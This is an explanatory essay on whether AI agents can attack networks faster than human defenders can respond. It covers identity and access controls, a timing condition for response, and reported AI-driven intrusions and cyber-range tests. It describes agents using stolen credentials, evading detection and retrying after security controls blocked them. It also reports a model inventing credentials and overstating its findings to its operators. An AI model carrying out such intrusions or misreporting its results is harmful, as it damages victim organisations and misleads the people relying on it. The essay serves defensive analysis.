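# AI agents as cyberattackers: control of digital identities, attack speed and human response time

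## How computer systems decide who may do what

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with software tools. Intruders now use agents to break into computer networks, which used to require a skilled person for nearly the whole attack. Meanwhile, organisations give access rights to more and more software, and sometimes let software grant those rights. Some security specialists worry that these two trends together could let an attack finish before defenders have time to act.

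Whether they are right depends a good deal on the accounts, passwords and permissions that determine who may do what on a computer system. Most of these controls are much older than AI agents, and many already ran without a person watching before agents arrived.

### From login to an open file

Suppose Nadia, who works in a company's accounts department, wants to open a spreadsheet of supplier payments.

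A digital identity is the record a computer system uses to recognise a person, program or agent and decide what it may do. Before Nadia logs in at work, her company's systems already hold a record of her username, her department and the groups she belongs to. According to the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an identity describes someone uniquely only "within a given context". Nadia has one identity at work and another at her bank, and the two need not be connected.

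Nadia types her password and taps a confirmation on her phone. This step is authentication, proving who you are, and the things she proves it with are credentials. A credential can also be a cryptographic key or a certificate, which programs tend to use. Strictly speaking, Nadia has proved only what NIST calls "possession and control" of the items that belong to the account. Whoever is logging in has her password and her phone, so it is usually safe to infer that the person is Nadia, but the login doesn't prove it.

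The login service now gives her browser an access token so that she doesn't have to type her password at every click. The browser presents this temporary credential with each request until it expires or someone revokes it. Some tokens last for months. If the company has single sign-on, the same login also gets her into email and the payments system. Many tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Fisher and Galluzzo explain in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agents and identity, that such a token carries no proof that its holder is the rightful one, so any person or program that obtains it can use it.

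Then Nadia clicks on the spreadsheet. The file server checks whether her identity has the privilege to open it. A privilege is a right to read, change or control something in a system. Deciding what an identity may do once it has authenticated is called authorisation. Nadia's group may read and edit the payments sheet, but only administrators may change the server's settings. Security staff try to follow a rule of "least privilege", which gives each identity only the access its work requires. The file opens, and the server logs Nadia's username, the file's name and the time.

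No person approved any of this on Monday morning. NIST defines authorising as making a decision to grant access, "typically automated by evaluating a subject's attributes". People had made their decisions earlier, when they agreed that Nadia should have an account, put her in the accounts group and settled what that group could open. In the past, too, people controlled access by setting up the identities and the rules, and by stepping in when something went wrong, rather than by checking each attempt to open a file.

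### People, fixed programs and AI agents

Nadia has a human identity. The company's systems also hold identities for programs, such as the job that copies the day's files to a backup store every night. The job has its own account, key and privileges, and it does the same thing at the same hour until somebody rewrites it. Mastrogiacomo (2025) argues in *AI Agents Are Eroding the Foundations of Cybersecurity* that agents are a third category beside people and machines. A purchasing agent, for example, might read suppliers' emails, compare offers and approve orders. Like the backup job, it is a program with an account and a key, but its owner gives it a goal and it works out the steps itself.

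Mastrogiacomo has a solid reason for drawing this line, although he may draw it too boldly given his work as chief strategy officer at a company called SPHERE and his book on governing AI identities. An administrator can list in advance every folder the backup job will need, but it is much harder to list everything the purchasing agent will need. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be predictable at deployment. The easy solution is to grant too much access. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings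 when it needs only those of the person asking.

Existing standards are of limited help because they deal mostly with people. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025), the NIST standard that the glossary belongs to, covers only natural persons, although the glossary's definition of "subject" also includes devices and software.

In practice the three kinds also overlap. NIST bloggers Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give an agent their own logins so it can do the work. If Nadia does this, the log will show her opening the payments sheet whether she or the agent did it, and neither her employer nor the bank can easily tell which. Fisher and Galluzzo want every agent to have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. An agent identity in this sense is a digital identity used by an AI agent that chooses its own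 steps towards a goal. How to issue and manage such identities is still under discussion. NIST's cybersecurity centre was asking for comments on its project in late 2026, according to the project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### The course of an intrusion

Defenders share a vocabulary for what intruders do, much of it from ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lists the catalogue's fourteen headings, each of which is a goal of the attacker. For most purposes, these can be grouped into four stages.

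- First access: the intruder gets the use of some machine or account inside the organisation.
- Lateral movement: the intruder spreads from that first machine or account to others, and the time this takes to begin is the breakout time, which averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026).
- Gaining privileges: the intruder obtains rights that the first account lacked, such as an administrator's.
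- Theft or damage: the intruder copies data out, or alters, interrupts or destroys systems.

The order of the stages varies, and an intruder may repeat the middle ones several times. The damage can also extend beyond computers. In one example incident from *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), an intruder steals credentials on a company's business network and uses them to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy physical equipment.

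An intruder can do much of this with malicious software (malware) or by logging in as somebody else. Logging in is harder to notice. Security software can look for malware by its contents or behavior, but a stolen login adds nothing foreign to the machine. The password is correct, the token is valid, the account already has its privileges, and the log entry looks like the account's owner opening a spreadsheet. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017) notes that intruders may avoid malware altogether for this reason.

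The defender can then judge only by behaviour. Nadia does not usually work at four in the morning, and she cannot log in from two cities within an hour when the flight between them takes nine. Such clues are weaker evidence than a malicious file, because people travel, work late and change jobs. They are weaker still for agents, because a purchasing agent may run at any hour and take a new route through the company's systems every day, which leaves less of a normal pattern to compare against. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an intruder takes over a tool that a purchasing agent relies on, and so gains the agent's privileges. The intruder then makes payments and changes contracts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, and the attack is detected late.

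The security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020 by the company's earlier count. These figures cover only one vendor's detections, and "malware-free" includes methods other than using stolen passwords, such as misusing approved connections between cloud services. The report's narrower finding that abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of incidents in cloud systems is probably a better guide to stolen logins.

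### What defenders do in turn

Defenders also work in stages, which Nelson and colleagues set out in NIST's guide to incident response. The first stage is detection. Software monitors networks, machines and logins and records far more events than anyone could read, so other software filters them to a number that analysts can review. A suspicious event is then treated as an incident only if someone declares it one or it meets a preset criterion.

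The team then investigates what happened, in what order, through which accounts, and how far the intrusion spread. Nelson and colleagues count determining the spread among the hardest parts of the job. A team that underestimates it may clean up three machines while the intruder remains active on a fourth.

Containment means stopping an intrusion from spreading, for example by isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account. Immediate containment can limit an investigation, because intruders reveal more when they do not know anyone is watching. Some organisations therefore let an intruder continue in a walled-off environment to gather evidence. The NIST guide warns that delaying containment can be dangerous, since the intruder may use the time to reach other systems.

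Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or privilege so that it no longer works anywhere. Nelson and colleagues divide it between two stages, putting the disabling of breached accounts under "eradication", along with deleting malware, and the changing of passwords under recovery. For an intrusion that relies on stolen logins, however, revocation is most of the remedy. Ending access everywhere is difficult because a token already in circulation can keep working for a while after the account behind it is gone.

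Recovery, the last and slowest step, means restoring files from clean backups, rebuilding systems and checking that they are sound. When NIST published the previous edition of its guide in 2012, response and recovery together usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Response time in the narrower sense, the time defenders need to detect an intrusion, decide what to do and carry it out, ends well before recovery does. This shorter time is what matters for whether an attack can finish before defenders stop it.

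Some of the response to attacks is already automatic. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting their security tools automatically quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also recommend that human responders still be able to choose and perform these actions by hand.

### Where a person has traditionally said yes

Four decisions about identities have customarily gone past a human being.

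The simplest decision about access is whether to open an account. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US government systems, requires designated people or roles to approve each request to create an account, according to the text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *AC-2 Account Management* applies this rule by requiring a named custodian to approve new accounts.

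Granting a privilege is the second, and the scrutiny is supposed to increase with the risk. In its discussion of the same entry, reprinted by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense in *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*, NIST asks people such as the system's owner or a senior security officer to give additional scrutiny to anyone who needs administrator rights.

Resetting a password is a more serious decision than it seems. Suppose Nadia is locked out of her account and calls the help desk. Someone there has to judge whether the caller is Nadia. If they mistake an impostor for her, the impostor gains control of her digital identity and every privilege attached to it.

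Disabling a user is routine when an employee leaves. The university's rule requires it, with good reason, since MITRE ATT&CK points out that nobody is around to notice odd activity on a departed colleague's account. Disabling a user can also be an emergency measure. An analyst who suspects that an intruder is using Nadia's login has to choose between cutting her off in the middle of the working day, perhaps for nothing, and waiting for better evidence.

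Software has been moving into all four for some time. A companion entry in NIST's catalogue, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers automated mechanisms that create, enable, modify, disable and remove accounts, and NIST includes it in the baselines for systems of moderate and high sensitivity. When the personnel department records that someone has left, a script that closes the account the same minute is safer than a memo that waits to be read, and a person still made the decision that triggered the script.

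Mastrogiacomo reports that in some organisations AI help-desk bots can unlock accounts and change permissions on their own. The bot judges each case itself, as the person who answered the phone used to do. In the debate over AI agents and cyberattacks, reduced human control refers both to agents like these and to software that applies rules written by people. In both cases, software makes some of the decisions to open an account, grant a privilege, reset a password or disable a user, and no person approves the individual step.

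## The argument that attacks could outrun human defenders

The fear that an attack could finish before anyone stops it rests on five premises. No single author lists them all, but most appear in two essays from autumn 2025, one by Mastrogiacomo and the other, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, by the security specialists Adkins, Evron and Schneier.

1. AI agents can carry out the steps of an attack without a person directing them throughout.
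2. Agents carry out those steps faster than people do.
3. Identity systems increasingly grant access with no human step.
4. Defenders still wait for a person to decide before they act.
5. Some of the harm is permanent.

According to this argument, an attack could do permanent harm before anyone had a real chance to prevent it. This follows only if the attack would do the harm in less time than people need to respond.

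### The timing condition

Defenders are in time only if

*detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm*

Both sides are measured from the intruder's first access. The left side is the response time, and its decision part includes the time defenders spend working out what is happening. The right side, the time to harm, is how long the attacker needs to do the damage the defenders want to prevent.

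Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network and needs 30 minutes to copy the customer records. Software raises an alarm after 5 minutes. An analyst takes 20 minutes to decide that the alarm is real and which account to disable, and disabling it everywhere takes another 10. The response is complete after 35 minutes, when the intruder has already copied the records. With a tool that disabled accounts in 1 minute, the response would be complete after 26 minutes and the records would be safe.

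Now suppose the attacker needs only 10 minutes. The new tool would not help, even if it worked instantly, because detection and decision alone take 25 minutes. The company would have to shorten the decision. It could let software disable the account as soon as the alarm sounds, under a rule that a person wrote months earlier. The response would then take 6 minutes, but the software would occasionally lock out the real Nadia when she worked late.

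The condition treats harm as a single moment, which is a simplification. An intruder who starts copying files at minute 30 may need two hours to copy them all, so a defender who arrives at minute 35 saves most of them. A fraudulent payment, however, may be complete in a second. The condition also applies to human intruders, who can beat defenders without being fast if, for example, nobody notices them for three weeks.

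### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument depends on premise 4, that human decisions are slow. If software could contain every attack without waiting for a person, defenders might still act too late in some cases, but human slowness would not be the reason.

The argument also depends on agents being fast enough (premise 2) that an attack takes less time than the response. An agent could work twice as fast as a human intruder and still be too slow to beat a good security team.

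Autonomy (premise 1) matters mainly because it makes the speed possible. If a person has to read each result and type the next instruction, the attack can go no faster than that person. Computer worms, which are fixed programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were outrunning defenders long before AI agents existed. But unlike a worm, which does only what its author foresaw, an agent can adjust to a network that its operator has never seen.

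Automatic access (premise 3) helps the attacker but isn't strictly necessary, because an intruder who has stolen an administrator's login already has the rights the attack requires. If the intruder needs a new privilege and a person must approve it, the approval step adds minutes or hours to the attack, and the person may refuse. An organisation that removes this step to save its staff time also removes the delay for the intruder.

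Permanent harm (premise 5) determines how much it matters if attackers outrun defenders, but doesn't affect whether they do. A company can restore deleted files from a good backup, but it cannot make stolen information secret again once a thief has read it.

### Why defenders wait for people

Defenders could avoid slow human decisions by letting software make them, but they cannot use AI in the way attackers can. David Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026).

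Chismon's reasons, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, concern feedback and blame. Automated tools work well when success is easy to detect, as it is for an attacker's program that either gets in or doesn't. Defence often has no such clear signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a faulty patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, while an attacker whose attempt fails usually loses very little. Chismon concluded that a person needs to judge each action and take responsibility for the result. He warned that some directors consider a defender who crashes the company's computers by mistake hardly better than an intruder who does it on purpose.

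The NCSC is building its own automated defence system, called Cyber Shield, so Chismon has no obvious motive to play down what such systems can do. But his phrase "each action" is probably too strong, because some routine containment is already automatic. His post suggests judging which actions to automate by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop is a good candidate by most of these criteria, while shutting down a hospital's login service is a poor one. The premise that defensive actions must wait for people therefore holds best for drastic measures, which a fast, widespread attack might also require.

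### Mastrogiacomo's essay

In an essay published on 10 September 2025, Mastrogiacomo starts with identity rather than speed. He argues that internet and company security rest on three usually unstated assumptions, and that agents violate all of them.

- **Identities are stable.** If Nadia changes her password, the person behind the account is still Nadia. An agent can rewrite its own operating logic, so the account may stay the same while whatever acts through it changes.
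- **Access is intentional.** Somebody asks to log in or run a process, and a system approves or refuses. Agents can request access, or grant it, outside any procedure that people approved beforehand.
- **Behaviour is regular.** People and machines do roughly the same things at roughly the same times. Agents can run day and night without producing patterns that monitoring software would recognise.

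He adds the condition that agents do this "without proper guardrails". An agent that cannot change its own instructions or grant access breaks at most the third assumption. The first assumption was already weak, because a stolen login lets a different person use the same account with no AI involved.

Mastrogiacomo describes two threats. The outside threat is an intruder's agent. Human intruders have always forged identities, but they had to do it by hand, and they left traces such as reused credentials or bursts of activity that followed working hours. An agent can probe continuously, change its behaviour to avoid detection and produce a new identity when a system challenges the old one. He calls this "adaptive camouflage".

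In this argument, the inside threat is the company's own agent. Without oversight, it may create accounts, copy access rights and collect tokens until it can reach systems that nobody meant it to touch. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the error can grow like feedback in a microphone. A company that governs its own agents badly also gives an intruder's agent more to take over.

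Mastrogiacomo mentions speed almost in passing, remarking that a hostile agent might operate "faster than oversight can respond". He gives no attack times or response times, and no case in which an agent acted too fast for defenders to respond. His essay supports the premise about automatic access much better than the one about speed.

Most of his remedies use tools that companies already own. He would record every agent as an identity with a named human owner, and send its high-risk actions through the ticketing system for a person to approve. He also wants "circuit breakers" that would automatically pause a rogue agent without "a frantic midnight call to an engineer", implicitly accepting that the engineer may be too slow.

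Mastrogiacomo, an identity-security executive with a book on governing AI identities, stands to gain if companies come to see agents as an identity problem. That is a good reason to look for support from other sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which have no such product to sell, give similar warnings about agents with too much access.

### A race that starts earlier

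In an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, Adkins and colleagues focus mostly on software flaws and say little about who grants access to whom. By October 2025, they already thought that agents rivalled elite human hackers and sometimes surpassed them. Their evidence included a contest in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing.

When a software flaw becomes known, the software's maker issues a patch and organisations install it. They have long assumed that they had time to do so before attackers could exploit the flaw, but Adkins and colleagues argue that this assumption no longer holds. The race to patch begins before there is any intruder to detect, so a company can lose it without an alarm sounding. However, defenders have hours or days rather than minutes, and installing patches is routine maintenance that needs less judgement than cutting off a user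 in an emergency.

This may be why they have more hope for defenders than their opening suggests. They imagine software makers using AI to find and fix flaws before release and, later, organisations running networks that patch themselves. It would then be unclear who is liable when an organisation's own patch breaks a vendor's product. The three writers call all of this speculation and acknowledge that AI attacks may not develop as they fear.

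### Speed, scale and persistence

According to Adkins and colleagues, an agent can be useful to an attacker if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Speed is how soon one attack does its harm. Scale is the number of targets an attacker can take on at once, and it slows defenders' response because alarms queue up. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alarm and ten alarms arrive together. She reaches the last one after three hours, so even a slow attack can succeed while she is busy with the other nine.

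An attacker that can keep trying is more likely to get in. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

A fast attack on one company may ruin the company and leave everyone else unharmed. To cause a catastrophe, meaning lasting harm to a large part of a society, an attacker would have to do damage that is hard to reverse, either to many targets or to a single target on which very many people depend, such as a power grid. Persistence would help, but an attacker who got in at the first attempt would not need it. The attacker would have to act faster than each victim's defenders and reach later victims before earlier ones could warn them.

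Mastrogiacomo says that a rogue agent inside a bank, a power grid or a military network would look like a threat to society as a whole. He may be right, but he doesn't explain how an agent with too many tokens at one firm could lead to the failure of a grid. Attackers may also lack a motive to cause such damage. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Criminals who want ransoms need victims who can still pay. But a state at war has other goals, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions might do great damage without any motive.

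### Old weaknesses and the case for prevention

The best reply to this argument is that defenders can mostly avoid racing the attackers. Three NCSC officials, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, made this case in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026.

Officials at the UK's cyber agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The intruders were using agent software originally built by security testers for authorised mock attacks, often with cheap open models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The officials found that the weaknesses were not new, but that attackers could now exploit them more quickly, cheaply and persistently. In an example quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), an agent can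 now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The officials wrote that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good practice and modern approaches such as zero trust, which means checking every request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. Where prevention works, the timing condition no longer matters. If the company has revoked the forgotten key, an agent gains nothing from finding it, however quickly it does so.

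The officials also reported that the current attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect. So far, this is evidence against the adaptive camouflage that Mastrogiacomo describes, although the officials warned that later versions of the software might be stealthier.

I expect "nearly everything" to hold for the attacks the NCSC has seen, but it covers only those, and the NCSC is most likely to learn of noisy attacks. The phrase also describes what organisations could do, and many have not done it despite having had years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a news release, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

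A harder test of good practice came a week later from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help. The network followed many recommended practices, the NCSC had reviewed its design, and AISI had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

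*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists large gaps in the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and lacked some protections a real one might have, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most importantly, automatic protection was running on the network's machines, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm.

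The result therefore weakens the case for relying on prevention alone, but it is fairly encouraging about whether defenders can respond in time. A team with the 35-minute response in the hypothetical example would have had hours to spare, provided it noticed the intrusion. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) points out that detection is useful only if defenders respond in time. The NCSC also cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and the reassurance of 24 November was about attackers who mostly lacked that ability.

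Two kinds of attack would get past even a diligent organisation. One uses flaws that nobody has reported and for which no patch exists. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has them look for such flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63% on the easy tasks and 39% on the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any tasks in the top "Elite" class. Good practice still helps after such a break-in, because an intruder who takes over a program with few privileges cannot do much with it.

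The other kind uses stolen logins. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key and are harder to steal. They do little about a token that an intruder has already copied, or about a company's own agent that an intruder controls. Martin reported in September 2026 that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Better basic security would have kept those credentials out of reach, as the NCSC argues. Once an intruder has a working credential, defenders have to notice the intrusion, decide how to respond and revoke the credential before the harm is done.

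## How much of an attack AI agents now carry out alone

The argument's first premise is that AI agents can carry out the steps of an attack without a person directing them throughout. Evidence from both real intrusions and simulated networks supports this premise much better than it did in 2025, although people still make some important decisions in real campaigns. Investigators of real intrusions see only part of what happened, while testers see nearly everything on simulated networks, but so far nobody has been defending those networks.

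### Who chooses the next step

Suppose an intruder has stolen Nadia's login and finds that it doesn't open the payments server.

When a server refuses access during a scripted attack, the program does whatever its author wrote for that case, such as moving to the next server on a list. If the author didn't foresee a refusal, the program fails. In an assisted attack, the intruder describes the problem to an AI model and chooses one of its suggestions. The model may have written all of the intruder's software, but nothing happens until the intruder acts. In an autonomous attack, an AI agent reads the refusal, decides what to try instead and tries it, perhaps while the intruder is asleep.

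An attack's speed doesn't show whether it was scripted. The Slammer worm of January 2003 contained no AI, and nobody steered it after its release, but it reached most of the servers it could infect in about ten minutes. It was a scripted attack because every copy did exactly what its author had programmed. It could exploit only one flaw, in one company's database software, so a server with the patch was safe from it.

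Real attacks often combine decisions made by people, by ordinary software and by the AI model. An agent normally runs inside a harness, ordinary software that passes the model's commands to other programs and returns the results. The harness's developer may fix the order of the stages in advance and let the model choose the steps within each one. An attack also counts as autonomous here if a person picks the victim and approves a few major moves, as long as nobody directs each step. Asking which decisions people kept for themselves is therefore more useful than asking whether an attack was "fully" autonomous.

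### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

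Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The company doesn't make clear what this is a percentage of, and applies it in different places to operations, effort and the whole campaign. It also gives times for two examples. In one, in which the intruders got into a system, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator's review took two to ten minutes. In the other, a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. If shorter tasks had shorter reviews, people did about 3 to 5% of the work by time.

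However, any such percentage gives equal weight to trivial and decisive steps, and the operators had kept the decisive ones. They chose the targets, approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, approved the use of stolen credentials to spread further, and decided which data to take and keep. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement, there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

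Like many defenders, the attackers had a human in the loop at those points, and the attack waited for that person's approval. Anthropic reports how long the reviews took but not how long Claude waited for them to start. If the operator was asleep when Claude needed approval, the victim's security team could have had a whole night to notice the intrusion.

The operators had good reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Invented credentials waste the attacker's time, and trying them may set off an alarm.

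Anthropic knew that an agent was at work because it runs the model and could examine how the accounts were using it. It argued that Claude was acting autonomously mainly because, at the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. Anthropic's announcement originally gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out as text, so it was probably analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to somebody.

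The speed of the requests is good evidence that Claude was not merely assisting a human, but a script can send requests just as quickly. Ruling out a script requires knowing what Claude did with the results. According to Anthropic, Claude worked out for itself which credentials opened which services and which stolen data were valuable. This describes autonomous work, but Anthropic did not publish the sessions behind it. The attackers' own software also tracked progress and managed the move from one phase to the next, so the campaign was probably scripted in part.

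In intrusions that Anthropic identified in June 2025, people directed the operations and used the model as an assistant. The September campaign was larger, and people intervened much less often.

### What the critics doubted

Many security specialists did not believe Anthropic's account, or at least its figure of 80 to 90%. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt". Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant with the same complaint. It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant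 that AI companies were using the scare to get rules that would suit them.

The complaint about missing evidence was fair. Outsiders could not check the figure then, and they still cannot from what Anthropic published with the report. The company also has a commercial interest, since it sells the model and advises security teams to use AI for defence. But it was admitting that its own product had broken into other organisations, which a company would be unlikely to invent for publicity.

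Other critics doubted that AI models could do such work. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not think the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cited researchers who had found that agents still needed human input to complete tasks with many steps. In their experience, agents also did not automate attacks much more effectively than decades-old hacking tools.

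This view was reasonable in November 2025 but is now out of date. Within five months, AISI had observed a model complete a 32-step attack without help, and by October 2026 CrowdStrike had found agents used in four more campaigns.

Beaumont also said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Anthropic agreed that they had relied mostly on standard security software. But an agent that uses only twenty-year-old methods can still be autonomous if it chooses every step itself. The old methods are good news for defenders, who already know how to look for them.

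### Campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that range from hacking to fraud and biological misuse. Riley (2026) presents the report's main finding about hacking in the headline *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*. A well-funded and professionally coordinated group ran the 2025 campaign. If Anthropic is right, agents have since replaced much of such a team, although a person is still in charge.

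These cases don't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel ones it had found, and warns that they aren't typical. It also sees only what people do with Claude, so it can't see an attacker who runs an open model on rented computers. The cases also don't show what the best models can do for a hacker, because the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which was about distillation, or training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities.

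CrowdStrike's report of 21 October 2026 is better evidence in one respect, because CrowdStrike did not have to infer autonomy from the speed of requests. It profiles four previously unknown attackers that the company traced between May and August. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) explains that all four had left their agent frameworks on web servers that anyone could open. CrowdStrike's researchers could therefore examine the attackers' set-up and see which models they used.

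Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises reporting by the magazine WIRED, describes four hacking groups, one working in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. They mostly used versions of Claude, and also used open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their targets included government bodies in Brazil and Colombia.

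The group that worked in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and took credentials and medical records from at least one of them. It used a "Supervisor" agent to pick each task and an "Executor" agent to carry it out, which almost exactly meets the definition of an autonomous attack. In one network, security controls blocked the agent's first attempt, and it switched to a different approach 29 seconds later, according to Columbus. A script could do the same if its author had planned for that obstacle, but here the researchers had access to the framework and could see that an agent chose the tasks.

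Two of the four groups had sophisticated harnesses and two had simple ones. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that the groups with simple harnesses still got into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on the size of such a campaign is the budget for running the model, not the difficulty of building the system around it. If so, attackers need less of the human skill that used to limit them. But Adam Meyers, who leads the company's tracking of attackers, told Columbus that the agents were using known weaknesses, not new ones. This fits what the NCSC saw in the autumn and suggests that the victims could have prevented many of these intrusions.

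The four groups are an unusual sample because they were careless enough to leave their own systems open to the public. More careful groups may use agents just as much and give researchers less to find, or they may be more skilled and do more of the work themselves. CrowdStrike also has a reason to exaggerate such attacks, because it sells protection against them, but a framework left on a public server is harder to exaggerate than an estimate.

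CrowdStrike's count of incidents is less reliable. With more than two months of 2026 left, its staff had already recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of the year as in the first. Some of that increase may be because staff have become better at recognising agents.

Recognising an agent is difficult when the attacker hasn't left its framework exposed. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns, followed by researchers at Palo Alto Networks, in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces of how they operated. Traces in a victim's systems are weaker evidence than the framework itself, because defenders must infer who or what was choosing the steps.

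In September 2026, a criminal's group of AI agents compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The same month, attackers got into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation that helps others fix security flaws. The institute says AI agents ran the rest of the attack.

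### Tests on simulated networks

Investigators of real attacks mostly learn of the ones that worked, and they can't be sure that no person helped the agent. In a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attack and defence, testers can run the same attack a dozen times, count the failures and make sure that no person steps in.

Before AISI used ranges, it tested models on short exercises that each require one skill. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

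A real attack is harder because it requires many such steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If one failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.95³², or about 19%. To succeed half the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 98% of the time. Agents can usually retry a failed step, so the real odds are better, but an agent that cannot recover from mistakes will rarely finish a long attack.

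AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports.

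The network was an easy target. It was small and weakly defended, and AISI had built in a route for the models to find. No defenders were active, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks by itself once it had access to them.

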